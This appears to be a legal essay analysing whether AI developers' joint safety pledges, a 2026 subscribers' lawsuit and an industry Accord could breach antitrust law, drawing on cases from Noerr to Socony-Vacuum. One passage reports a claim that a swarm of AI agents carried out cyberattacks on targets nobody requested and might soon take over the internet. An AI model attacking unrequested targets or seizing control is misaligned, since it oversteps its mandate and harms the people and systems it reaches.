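Developers that make separate promises on different days are in the safest position. Anthropic published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company wrote its own thresholds and could explain them without mentioning a competitor. A gap in time helps less when a company adopts a text its rivals have already accepted, as Apple did with the White House commitments.

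Identical promises made on a single day resemble Interstate Circuit more closely. The seven companies of July 2023 knew about one another, accepted the same wording and let the White House announce their promises together. They would answer that each made its promise to the government and would have done so alone, because refusing a president would hurt its business. The guitar manufacturers explained their dealings with Guitar Center in the same way. This explanation is plausible for most of the eight commitments, such as the one on outside testing, because they required little and brought good publicity. It is less plausible for the promise to set up or join a forum for shared standards, which no company could keep alone.

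A plaintiff who has a jointly signed document does not need plus factors to show that the firms agreed to something. Six companies signed the Accord, and its text uses "we". A signatory could still argue that it made its promise to the public and not to its competitors, but I doubt a judge would give that argument much weight, because the same companies also agreed to meet regularly.

A conditional promise can be riskier than a signature, because its terms show that the firm wants its rivals to act too. Lawfare reported that one market-leading AI developer has written that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its plan for slowing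 down had to cover the industry. Such a statement alone is at most an offer. If a rival replies that it accepts and both then slow down, a plaintiff has the exchange of assurances that the Supreme Court looked for in Monsanto.

A plaintiff may lose even when a company publicly says it would consider following a competitor and then does so. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investment analysts that his airline would strongly consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta did. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. A federal judge in Atlanta let the passengers' case go ahead in 2010. After the parties had spent years exchanging documents, he ruled for the airlines in 2017 because the evidence was at least as consistent with independent decisions as with an agreement.

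### An agreement to do what?

The signatures on the Accord prove that the companies agreed to its controls, audits and meetings, but none of these requires a company to make fewer models, charge more or delay a release. A plaintiff could correctly argue that the signatories agreed not to compete by skipping audits, but she would have to show under the rule of reason that this left customers worse off.

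She needs other evidence for the more dangerous claim, that the companies also agreed to slow development. She could quote Amodei's remark that the Accord was only "a start", but he may have meant a start towards legislation, and the five other companies did not say it. She could also point to the regular meetings, but under *Musical Instruments* a meeting shows only that rivals had an opportunity to agree. She would need evidence connecting the meetings to the delays, such as minutes recording a discussion of release dates, or several companies dropping planned releases in the week after a meeting.

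Developers might also agree to something harmful without writing anything down. The plaintiff's only difficulty would then be proving that they agreed.

### Can a government be the hub?

Lawyers describe some conspiracies as wheels. One party, the hub, makes a deal with each of several competitors, the spokes, and the competitors' understanding with one another forms the rim. In Musical Instruments, the court found no plausible rim, which left only separate deals between one retailer and its suppliers.

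Toys "R" Us wanted manufacturers to stop selling their popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers didn't want to lose a growing group of customers while their competitors kept it, so Toys "R" Us went from one to the next and passed on each company's assurance that it would go along if the others did. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves.

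In principle, a president or minister could act as the hub, as the toy retailer did. Nobody could sue the American government for this, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of that government, was outside the antitrust laws. Plaintiffs could still sue the companies, but they would need evidence that the companies had agreed with one another, and a government's involvement can make that evidence harder or easier to find. If an official asks each company separately to hire an outside auditor, each has its own reason to accept, which makes an agreement among them harder to prove. If the official instead tells one developer that the other five will delay their models until March if it does the same, the official has carried an assurance between competitors, much as the retailer did.

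At the signing of the Accord, the company heads sat at one table and could hear each other's promises directly. A plaintiff would not need a hub-and-spoke theory to explain how each company knew what the others had accepted. Whether the government's invitation protects the companies from liability is a separate question.

### The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026, on the theory that the companies made an agreement in public. The case, Buist v. Anthropic PBC, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paid subscribers to the four services nationwide. *The AI slowdown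 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The case centres on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two would give researchers time to make the models safer.

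Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so whether or not its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some forms of coordination between developers were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He also said pacing did not mean halting model training, and that a coordinated strategy would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

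Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head the other three defendants, publicly expressed agreement with the proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination further back, to a statement that senior employees of several leading developers signed in July. The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

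| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Senior staff of several developers sign the statement on slowing down |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Altman, Musk and Hassabis reply in agreement |
| 14 September | Altman says that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
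| 18 September | The subscribers sue |
| 29 September | Six companies, including all four defendants, sign the Accord |

The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their evidence is executives' statements and press reports, and Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes in the complaint. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis that ChatGPT wrote, adds that the plaintiffs allege a working group of competitors that had operated since July. If they can support that allegation, it may help their case more than the essay does.

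Their theory of harm is that subscribers are paying for services that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false. They also accept that any company may decide by itself to slow down, and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their objection, Huamani reported, is to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

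### Would the complaint survive a motion to dismiss?

A defendant in such a case normally asks the judge to dismiss it before the parties exchange evidence. Some may first try to move their subscribers' claims to private arbitration. Microsoft failed to do so in a separate case brought by ChatGPT users, but it persuaded a California federal judge to dismiss their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Those users complained about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's cloud, so the ruling is of little help in deciding whether four developers agreed to slow down.

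The defendants in Buist would rely heavily on a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision about memory chips. Buyers had accused Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix of using public statements, some to investors, to coordinate slower growth in supply. The court upheld the dismissal because, in a market with three large producers, each would watch the others and might well restrain output on its own. AI developers also watch each other closely. Each of the four could have concluded from the summer's incidents that its own models needed more time, and a chief executive who praises a competitor's essay may simply think it is right.

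The subscribers can answer that the chip makers talked about their own plans, whereas Amodei asked his competitors to coordinate and they replied to him. They can cite a 2016 decision in which a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss claims that four airlines had limited the number of seats on the market, partly because of executives' public statements about "capacity discipline". They also have Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies had been working together in private, an admission the memory-chip makers had not made.

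It is much less clear what the companies discussed in those weeks. They could have talked about testing methods or stolen model weights. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The talks therefore need not have concerned pace. The Ninth Circuit requires an antitrust complaint to explain "who, did what, to whom (or with whom), where, and when". The subscribers can say who spoke and when, but they have more trouble saying what the companies agreed to do, since no public statement specified how much any company would slow down, from what date, or how the others would check.

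Amodei's request for a waiver can also be read two ways. The plaintiffs present it as proof that he knew he was proposing coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that the companies went ahead regardless. But a person who says he needs permission before doing something has not yet agreed to do it. Altman's statement was also narrower than the plaintiffs suggest. Fortune reported that, after welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, he said OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could have meant audits.

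The same ambiguity would complicate an FTC case over an invitation to collude. Valassis described terms that its rival could accept just by changing its prices. Amodei's essay also addressed governments, and it described cooperation that he said would need the government's support. An enforcer could still object to the passage on limiting the rate of progress, but the essay is a weaker example of an invitation than the Valassis call.

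SpaceXAI has the best chance of early dismissal. Lehane did not name it among the companies that OpenAI had been working with, so the main evidence against it is Musk's public reply. All four defendants can also point out that the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay and have not identified any delayed model. These facts do not defeat the claim that the defendants agreed, because an agreement can violate Section 1 before the parties carry it out. They do make it hard for a subscriber to show that she has already lost money, although a threatened loss could be enough for an injunction.

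If the subscribers amend their complaint, they will have to decide how to handle the Accord. It shows that all four defendants were willing to make joint promises on AI safety eleven days after the suit began, and it commits them to further meetings. But the Accord includes audits and no limit on pace, and the defendants' lawyers would surely ask why the companies should be held to a bargain that isn't in the document they signed. The subscribers would reply that companies already being sued over a slowdown would not put one in writing.

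The judge seems slightly more likely than not to dismiss the complaint as filed, with permission to amend it. The judge could find it plausible that at least three of the companies were coordinating but still require the plaintiffs to specify what the companies agreed to do. One account from inside the July discussions, or evidence that two companies postponed a release together, could change that outcome.

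## Petitioning immunity and where it stops

If the subscribers proved that the developers had agreed to slow down, the developers could still claim petitioning immunity, arguing that they had been exercising their constitutional right to petition the government. This immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases, protects developers who lobby together for a law. But if Congress doesn't pass the law, it probably doesn't protect an agreement among them to carry out the law's terms anyway.

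### Railroads against truckers

After the Second World War, American railroads saw competition from trucks for long-distance freight as a threat to their survival. Twenty-four of them were sued over a publicity campaign against heavy trucks in Pennsylvania. The public relations firm that ran the campaign had passed off much of its own material as the views of independent civic groups. The governor had vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy a competitor.

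In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for railroads that had jointly sought legislation. The Court thought that an agreement to ask for a law bore little resemblance to a cartel, whose members agree to "jointly give up their trade freedom" or to take away someone else's. It added that elected officials cannot represent people who aren't free to tell them what they want. The Bill of Rights also guarantees the right to petition the government, and the Court would not lightly assume that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to invade that right.

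On this reasoning, the railroads' motives didn't matter. The Court expected people to lobby for their own advantage and observed that those with money at stake probably supply much of the information governments act on. The deception didn't matter either, because the Sherman Act "condemns trade restraints, not political activity". The truckers may have lost some customers directly because of the campaign, but the Court treated that loss as a side effect of trying to influence the law.

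United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965) concerned lobbying of an executive official. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mine owners of plotting to drive small mines out of business. As part of the alleged plot, they had jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. The Court held that this lobbying was lawful, even as part of a wider illegal scheme, and that the small company could not recover damages for the Secretary's action. The Court did not extend this protection to an alleged private agreement between the union and the large owners to impose their wage scale on the small mines.

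Officially, the Court in Noerr was interpreting the Sherman Act. More than 25 years later, the law journal article *Antitrust and the First Amendment* traced much of the continuing uncertainty about the doctrine to the Court's failure to decide whether the doctrine rests on the Constitution. This question affects AI developers because subscribers can add claims under state antitrust laws. The First Amendment limits California's antitrust statute, while an interpretation of a federal statute does not. A bar journal survey, *Noerr-Pennington* (2014), cites courts that treated the doctrine as constitutional and therefore applied it to state claims.

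### Petitions that nobody means

The immunity applies only to genuine petitioning. In Noerr, the Court said that a publicity campaign could be a "mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. Later cases developed this exception.

In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim that large trucking companies had agreed to oppose their smaller competitors' applications for operating rights, regardless of merit. The Court confirmed that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts. But it let the suit go ahead because a pattern of baseless objections could shut competitors out of both.

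City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising (1991) involved a company that controlled more than 95 percent of the billboard business in Columbia, South Carolina, and had close ties to city officials. After a competitor arrived, the city restricted new billboards. The competitor claimed that the company and the officials had conspired, but the Supreme Court refused to create an exception to antitrust immunity for conspiracies with officials. The lobbying was not a sham either, because the company wanted the restrictions and got them. A sham petitioner uses the process itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a rival, for instance by filing hopeless objections to the rival's licence to cause expense and delay. Friendly relations with the White House would therefore not remove AI developers' immunity for lobbying it.

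Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993) supplied a test for lawsuits. Film studios had sued a hotel that rented videodiscs to its guests, and the hotel replied that the copyright suit was a sham. The Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The suit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
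2. The litigant brought it to interfere directly with a competitor's business through the process of suing, rather than through the result.

A judge considers the litigant's motive only after finding the suit baseless. The studios lost their copyright claim, but they had reasonable grounds for bringing it, so they kept their immunity.

The sham exception is unlikely to apply to developers that lobby together for AI regulation, because they apparently want the regulation they request. But a sincere political purpose does not protect everything they do to achieve it, as the Supreme Court made clear in 1988.

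### When firms do it themselves

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law with little or no change. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings. Almost all conduit sold at the time was steel. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, at a cost of more than $100,000. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390.

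In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court accepted that this aim was genuine but denied immunity, 7–2. It said the protection depended on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint. This restraint came from a private association with no official authority, and many of the people who controlled its decisions stood to gain by keeping a competitor out. The jury had found that the steel group acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but this did not give it immunity either.

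The plastic manufacturer won $3.8 million, before trebling, for sales it lost because of the code's own influence on the market. The award excluded sales it lost because governments had adopted the code. Courts can therefore divide a plaintiff's losses by whether private firms or a government caused them.

The Court also explained what would follow if every sincere attempt to influence government were immune. Competitors could fix a price as long as they meant to propose it to a regulator. They could restrict output together and say they wanted to "dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". AI developers that paused development together to alarm Congress into regulating them would be relying on almost the same argument if they claimed immunity.

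The two dissenting justices feared that the decision would expose people who help write safety codes to antitrust suits. The majority conceded that the case was "close to the line". Two years later, all nine justices agreed in an easier case.

Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly took court-appointed criminal cases earned $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983, about 90 percent of them refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The boycott severely disrupted the criminal courts, and the city gave in. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers' wish for favourable legislation did not exempt their agreement from the Sherman Act. The lawyers had restrained trade themselves to obtain legislation, whereas in *Noerr* any restraint would have come from the law the railroads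 wanted. Three justices dissented only on whether the per se rule should apply to a boycott that was also a form of expression.

The Constitution does protect some boycotts. In 1982 the Court protected a boycott of white merchants that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People organised to demand racial equality. In Allied Tube it explained that those boycotters were consumers who would not profit from reduced competition. AI developers could argue that a joint pause costs them sales and serves the public. But a pause could also save them a lot of money on training without losing them customers to rivals, so a court would probably see them as more like the Washington lawyers.

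### The same promise at five stages

Suppose the six signatories of the Accord want every developer to wait 90 days between finishing a frontier model and releasing it, so that outsiders can test it. The Accord's reported terms contain no such rule. The table shows how the companies' protection would change as they moved from asking for the rule to enforcing it among themselves.

| Stage | What the companies do | Likely immunity |
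|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Ask Congress together for a 90-day rule | Yes |
| Negotiating | Work out a text with officials | Yes, for talks that serve a request to the government |
| Announcing | Sign and publicise a promise to wait | For political speech, but not for the promise |
| Carrying out | Hold back finished models | No |
| Policing | Check on one another and punish early releases | No, except for genuine complaints to the government |

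While lobbying, the companies can agree on a draft bill, share lobbyists and pay for joint advertisements. If Congress then passes the rule, a subscriber who has to wait for a better model cannot recover damages from the companies that asked for it, because the law caused her loss. The companies are also free to ask for an antitrust exemption, as AI companies have done. Amodei petitioned the government in his essay too, writing that it would help for the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, as Huamani reported. The subscribers in Buist accept that companies may make such requests.

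The companies could not begin jointly following the rule while waiting for Congress to vote. If they began in January and the law took effect in July, a court following Allied Tube could hold them responsible for delays before July and attribute later ones to the law.

Negotiating with officials is also largely safe. When officials are choosing between a regulation, an executive order and a voluntary text, companies may try to influence that choice, and they need to talk to one another to reach a joint position. But if two executives compare release dates in the corridor, they are not asking the government for anything, and the meeting next door does not protect them. The law is less clear when the officials have nothing to decide. If the White House would welcome any text the companies could agree on, a plaintiff could argue that the officials were only an audience for a private negotiation.

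It is also unclear whether the immunity would protect the companies that signed the Paris Call, because they were dealing with foreign governments and courts have disagreed about whether it covers lobbying abroad. In 1971 a federal judge in California declined to apply it to lobbying of the ruler of Sharjah, on the Persian Gulf, reasoning that Noerr was about Americans' relations with their own representatives. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, took the opposite view in the early 1980s, seeing no reason to penalise conduct abroad that the law would protect at home.

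The immunity probably ends when the companies promise one another that they will act whether or not the government does. Announcing support for a law requiring a 90-day wait is political speech. But if the companies promise to wait 90 days even without a law, they are not petitioning the government, and the promise affects customers without any official decision. The Accord's suggestion that the measures might become law is close to a petition, but the signatories also commit to the measures regardless, which would make it difficult to argue that the audits were only a way of influencing legislation.

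A company without immunity does not break the law just by signing a pledge, but it has to defend the agreement on the merits. An agreement to hire outside auditors may well be lawful. The loss of immunity matters much more if the agreement is to hold models back.

When the companies hold back finished models to keep the promise, the harm to subscribers comes directly from their own decisions, and asking for a law afterwards would not give them immunity. In the tobacco litigation, the Third Circuit wrote that firms cannot immunise an anticompetitive agreement "merely by subsequently requesting legislative approval". The First Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Amphastar v. Momenta* (2017). A drug maker and its partner had not told a private standards body about a pending patent application that could cover a testing method the body was considering, and they later sued a competitor for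 infringing the patent. The court held that the lawsuit did not give them immunity for their earlier conduct towards the standards body.

Policing is the stage furthest from petitioning. The Supreme Court noted in Allied Tube that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter antitrust scrutiny than an agreement on the standard itself. If the six companies inspected one another's release records and cut off help to one that released early, they would be acting as a regulator without the legal authority to do so. But any of them could tell the FTC or a congressional committee that a rival had broken a public promise, and that complaint would be a petition, immune unless it was a sham.

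### The tobacco settlement

The best precedents for AI developers come from the tobacco industry. In the 1990s, American states sued the largest tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. In June 1997, the companies and the states' attorneys general jointly asked Congress for a national settlement that included an express antitrust exemption. Congress rejected the proposal in 1998. That November, the companies and 46 states signed a settlement without an exemption, in which the companies agreed to pay about $200 billion over 25 years.

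The settlement also discouraged competition. A small manufacturer that joined early owed the states nothing unless its market share grew beyond roughly its earlier level. The states had a financial incentive to pass laws that made manufacturers outside the settlement pay into escrow for each sale. According to cigarette wholesalers, the large companies could have paid for the settlement by raising prices 19 cents a pack, but they immediately raised them 45 cents and later another 31.

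The wholesalers sued. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed that their complaint described an illegal cartel to limit output but upheld the dismissal. The court saw no reason to treat a settlement with a state differently from other ways of petitioning it. It held that the immunity covered harm from the settlement as well as from the negotiations, even if the conduct would otherwise have been illegal per se.

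The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge in *Buist*, reached the same result in *Sanders v. Brown* (2007). A smoker alleged that the tobacco companies had raised their prices by $12.20 a carton between late 1998 and early 2002, more than twice what they needed to meet their obligations. The court held that the companies were immune for negotiating with California and for any price increases that resulted directly from the state's actions.

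AI developers could point to several similarities. They too are rivals in an industry that officials consider dangerous, sought an antitrust exemption, and negotiated with a government that wanted the result. President Trump signed the Accord himself, so the companies can argue that it is an agreement with the government and not just among competitors.

The government's different role weakens the comparison with the tobacco settlement. The states gave up their lawsuits against the tobacco companies in return for money and restrictions on advertising. State courts approved the settlement and could punish a company for defying an order to comply. State legislatures passed laws to put parts of it into effect. Under the Accord's reported terms, the government gave up no legal claim and gained no power to enforce the promises. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no court could use the Accord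 to order it to hire another. If the companies later agreed to wait 90 days, the wait would be even harder to attribute to the government, since the president did not sign any such term.

Both courts recognised limits to this immunity. In Bedell, the Third Circuit said that passive government approval is not enough, which is a problem whenever officials encourage a pledge without requiring anything. The Ninth Circuit drew on an earlier decision that protected restraints created by the government as long as they were "not simply government approval of private conduct". It added that later agreements among the tobacco companies to run an output cartel might not be immune, but the smoker had not alleged any. The subscribers in Buist do allege an agreement among the companies themselves, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which binds their judge, may help them more than the defendants.

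Even for tobacco, the immunity was controversial. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that favours strong enforcement, urged the Supreme Court to review Bedell in its first submission to the Court, objecting that the ruling protected more than the companies' petitioning. The Court declined in 2002, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The Third Circuit had refused the companies state-action immunity because no state supervised cigarette prices, but it still protected them from liability as petitioners. An article published by Competition Policy International defends immunity for settlements with governments but not for those between private parties, and notes that the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

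These precedents would be much more useful to developers if a state sued them over dangerous models. If the developers settled the case by agreeing to the 90-day wait, and a court approved the terms and could enforce them, the developers would have a strong claim to immunity in both circuits for the wait itself. They would still need another defence if they used their compliance meetings to agree on subscription prices.

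### Lobbying as evidence

A plaintiff can sometimes use protected lobbying as evidence about other conduct. In Pennington, the Supreme Court said a trial judge could admit it if it tended to show the purpose and character of that conduct, and if its value as evidence outweighed the risk of unfair prejudice.

Suppose four developers ask Congress to let them coordinate a slowdown, Congress refuses, and all four postpone their next models in the same month. The request cannot make them liable. But a plaintiff could offer it as evidence that they wanted a joint slowdown and had worked out what one would involve, which makes it harder to believe that the four delays were a coincidence. The plaintiff would still need other evidence that they had agreed, because companies often ask Congress for things that they do not then arrange among themselves.

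The companies may be able to keep some of their lobbying files private. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment can protect a political campaign's internal messages from disclosure in a lawsuit. That protection would not cover a public letter to Congress, or an email in which two developers discussed what to do if Congress refused. A judge who admitted the letter could tell the jury that writing it was lawful and that they should consider it only as evidence of why the companies later delayed their models.

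## Government encouragement without a legal duty

Petitioning immunity covers requests that companies make to officials, but a convened pledge usually begins when officials ask companies to act together. This is encouragement, which can also include praise or pressure but leaves a company legally free to refuse, unlike compulsion, which imposes a binding legal duty. In a 1940 case about an attempt to raise gasoline prices during the Depression, the Supreme Court held that encouragement from federal officials does not make an illegal agreement legal.

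### The oil companies' buying programme

In 1933 and 1934, wells in East Texas produced 150,000 to 200,000 more barrels of oil a day than the state allowed. Small refiners with little storage had to sell their gasoline for whatever they could get, and this "distress gasoline" pulled down prices for everybody. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let firms obtain an antitrust exemption for agreements the government approved. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes administered the act for the oil industry, with help from a Petroleum Administrative Board. In July 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, an executive at Socony-Vacuum, to organise committees to end local price wars.

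Arnott's group went further. From March 1935, the major oil companies regularly found out how much surplus gasoline the independent refiners had, assigned each refiner to a buyer, and bought the surplus at the market price. Arnott told officials that no company was obliged to buy. The lowest quoted price of regular gasoline in the Oklahoma market rose from 4.375 cents a gallon on 4 March to 5.625 cents on 3 June, and the average price at service stations in 28 Midwestern cities rose a cent.

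According to the Court's opinion, officials knew a good deal about the programme. In March 1935 the board's chairman asked Arnott whether the buying violated the antitrust laws. Arnott said he did not believe so, and there was no evidence that the board told him to stop. In April, Ickes warned Arnott by letter that agreements that might conflict with those laws needed specific approval, and offered to consider any that Arnott sent him. The board then asked to attend every meeting on stabilising prices, but Arnott's group considered that impossible.

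The companies offered to prove that the board had been more enthusiastic than this suggests. They said the board's chairman asked Arnott in May to do for Pennsylvania's refineries what he had done in the middle of the country. They also said Arnott's lawyer had called Ickes's original letter "for all practical purposes a complete protection".

The exemption system collapsed in mid-1935, after the Supreme Court struck down the act's industry codes, but the companies kept buying well into 1936. The Justice Department, part of the same Roosevelt administration as Ickes, prosecuted them. A jury convicted them and an appeals court reversed, but the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions in *U.S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

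The companies admitted that they had never obtained approval under the act, but argued that the officials' support helped to show that the programme was reasonable. The Court answered that price fixing is illegal per se, so reasonableness was irrelevant and the trial judge had rightly excluded much of the evidence of that support. It added that government employees could not have given the companies immunity even if they had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it, because "Congress had specified the precise manner and method of securing immunity". Otherwise, the Court said, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy. The companies also had no defence in the fact that they and the government wanted the same thing.

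An AI developer probably could not defend itself by arguing that the oil companies ignored a procedure that was open to them, whereas Congress has created none for AI safety pledges. The Court said that no private group could use such methods "without specific Congressional authority", so a developer with no procedure to follow is in a weaker position than Arnott was. Congress has also created a procedure for some voluntary agreements in the Defense Production Act, but the Accord's reported terms do not invoke it.

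### Acting for a government, or with its blessing

Two later cases tested whether firms do better when a government gives them a formal role or publicly supports what they do.

During the Second World War, the Canadian government appointed a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide to buy and allocate vanadium, a metal that strengthens steel. Continental Ore, a small American competitor, had sold vanadium products to a Canadian steelmaker in 1942 and lost the business in 1943. It alleged that Union Carbide had used the appointment to shut it out. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide Corp.* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the appointment did not protect Union Carbide, since nothing indicated that Canadian law or any Canadian official had required the subsidiary to exclude a competitor. Petitioning immunity did not apply either, because Union Carbide had been trading rather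 than asking for a law. A developer that ran a testing programme at a government's request would have the same difficulty claiming protection if it used the programme to keep a rival's model off the market.

Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar (1975) began when a couple buying a house needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. The first lawyer quoted the minimum fee on the county bar association's list. The couple wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The county association pointed out that the State Bar, an official agency, had supported fee schedules and warned lawyers against habitually undercutting them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the couple. That the state had "prompted" the fixed fees did not exempt them from antitrust law, because no Virginia statute or court rule required them.

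The Court later relaxed this rule for state governments. Since 1985, private firms have been able to claim state-action immunity without showing that the state compelled their conduct, although the state must still do much more than approve of it.

### From silence to a binding order

An official can do anything from ignoring an agreement to ordering it. The table arranges these possibilities by how much choice the firms keep.

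| What the official does | Example | Likely effect on a Section 1 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | The petroleum board hears about the buying programme and does not object | None |
| Praises | A president applauds rivals for regulating themselves | None |
| Invites | The White House asks developers to accept a list of promises | No immunity, but it may explain why each firm said yes |
| Threatens | An official warns that firms that refuse will lose federal contracts | No settled immunity, but it may weaken the evidence that rivals agreed with one another |
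| Orders | A statute makes every developer wait 90 days before release | Firms that merely obey have made no agreement |

The entry for orders rests on Fisher v. City of Berkeley (1986). Landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent controls amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court held that the landlords had not agreed on anything by charging the rents the city imposed, so Section 1 did not apply. Likewise, if Congress imposed the 90-day wait, developers would not be making an agreement by obeying it. They would still be liable for any separate agreement, such as one to wait 120 days.

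In 2023, White House officials invited AI companies to accept a list of commitments. Seven companies accepted, knowing that an executive order was on the way. The coming order gave each company a reason to cooperate, but each could still have refused.

The Accord falls between government praise and government invitation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with President Trump, described its terms as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles themselves. If they did, the government provided the occasion for commitments that the companies mostly wrote.

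Trump's description could cause the companies trouble. He told reporters that they were "really going to be policing each other", but under the written terms each company polices itself through its own staff, auditor and directors. A plaintiff could quote the president as evidence that the signatories had also reached an unwritten understanding to enforce the promises against one another. The companies would answer, plausibly, that he was speaking loosely, and Basu reported that he also praised their "self-policing". Still, a company that relies on the president's encouragement may also have to accept the other things he said while giving it.

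### Threats without law

The hardest cases involve a threat that isn't backed by a statute or order. Suppose an official calls the heads of six developers and tells each that any company releasing a new model before March will lose its federal contracts. All six wait, knowing from the export controls of June 2026 that the government can hurt them quickly.

If each developer gave in separately, a plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement among them, because each had a strong reason to wait whatever the others did. President Carter's campaign against inflation similarly let each company comply without asking for a promise from any competitor. In 1978 he asked companies to keep pay and price increases within voluntary limits, and told federal agencies not to award contracts above $5 million to companies that failed to certify that they had complied. A federal appeals court upheld the policy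 in 1979.

The developers' position is much weaker if they respond to the call by meeting to decide how long they will all wait. A commitment made reluctantly can still be an agreement. In Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts Corp. (1968), the Supreme Court said that dealers who had unwillingly accepted a franchisor's restrictions could still claim a combination between themselves and the franchisor. The criminal defence of duress wouldn't help the developers either, since it generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

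Pressure from a government is arguably different because a developer cannot switch to another federal government the way a dealer can switch suppliers. It also seems unfair for one branch of government to punish what another demanded. Courts have recognised that officials can coerce people without using formal powers. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship although the distributors were legally free to ignore them. In 2024 it applied the same reasoning to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

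But in both cases the injured party was suing officials for violating the Constitution. Neither decision gave the companies that yielded to the pressure a defence against lawsuits by their own customers. A judge would probably tell a threatened developer that it should have challenged the threat in court, or complied without coordinating with competitors.

Much would therefore depend on who chose the terms. If an official dictated the same date to six companies, the threat explains both why they waited and why they waited equally long, but if the companies chose the date themselves, it explains only why they attended the talks. A firm that could not safely refuse to attend can still make a private agreement there, and Zuckerberg's account of who drafted the Accord would make it difficult for its signatories to say that the government had dictated their promises.

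### What encouragement can still do

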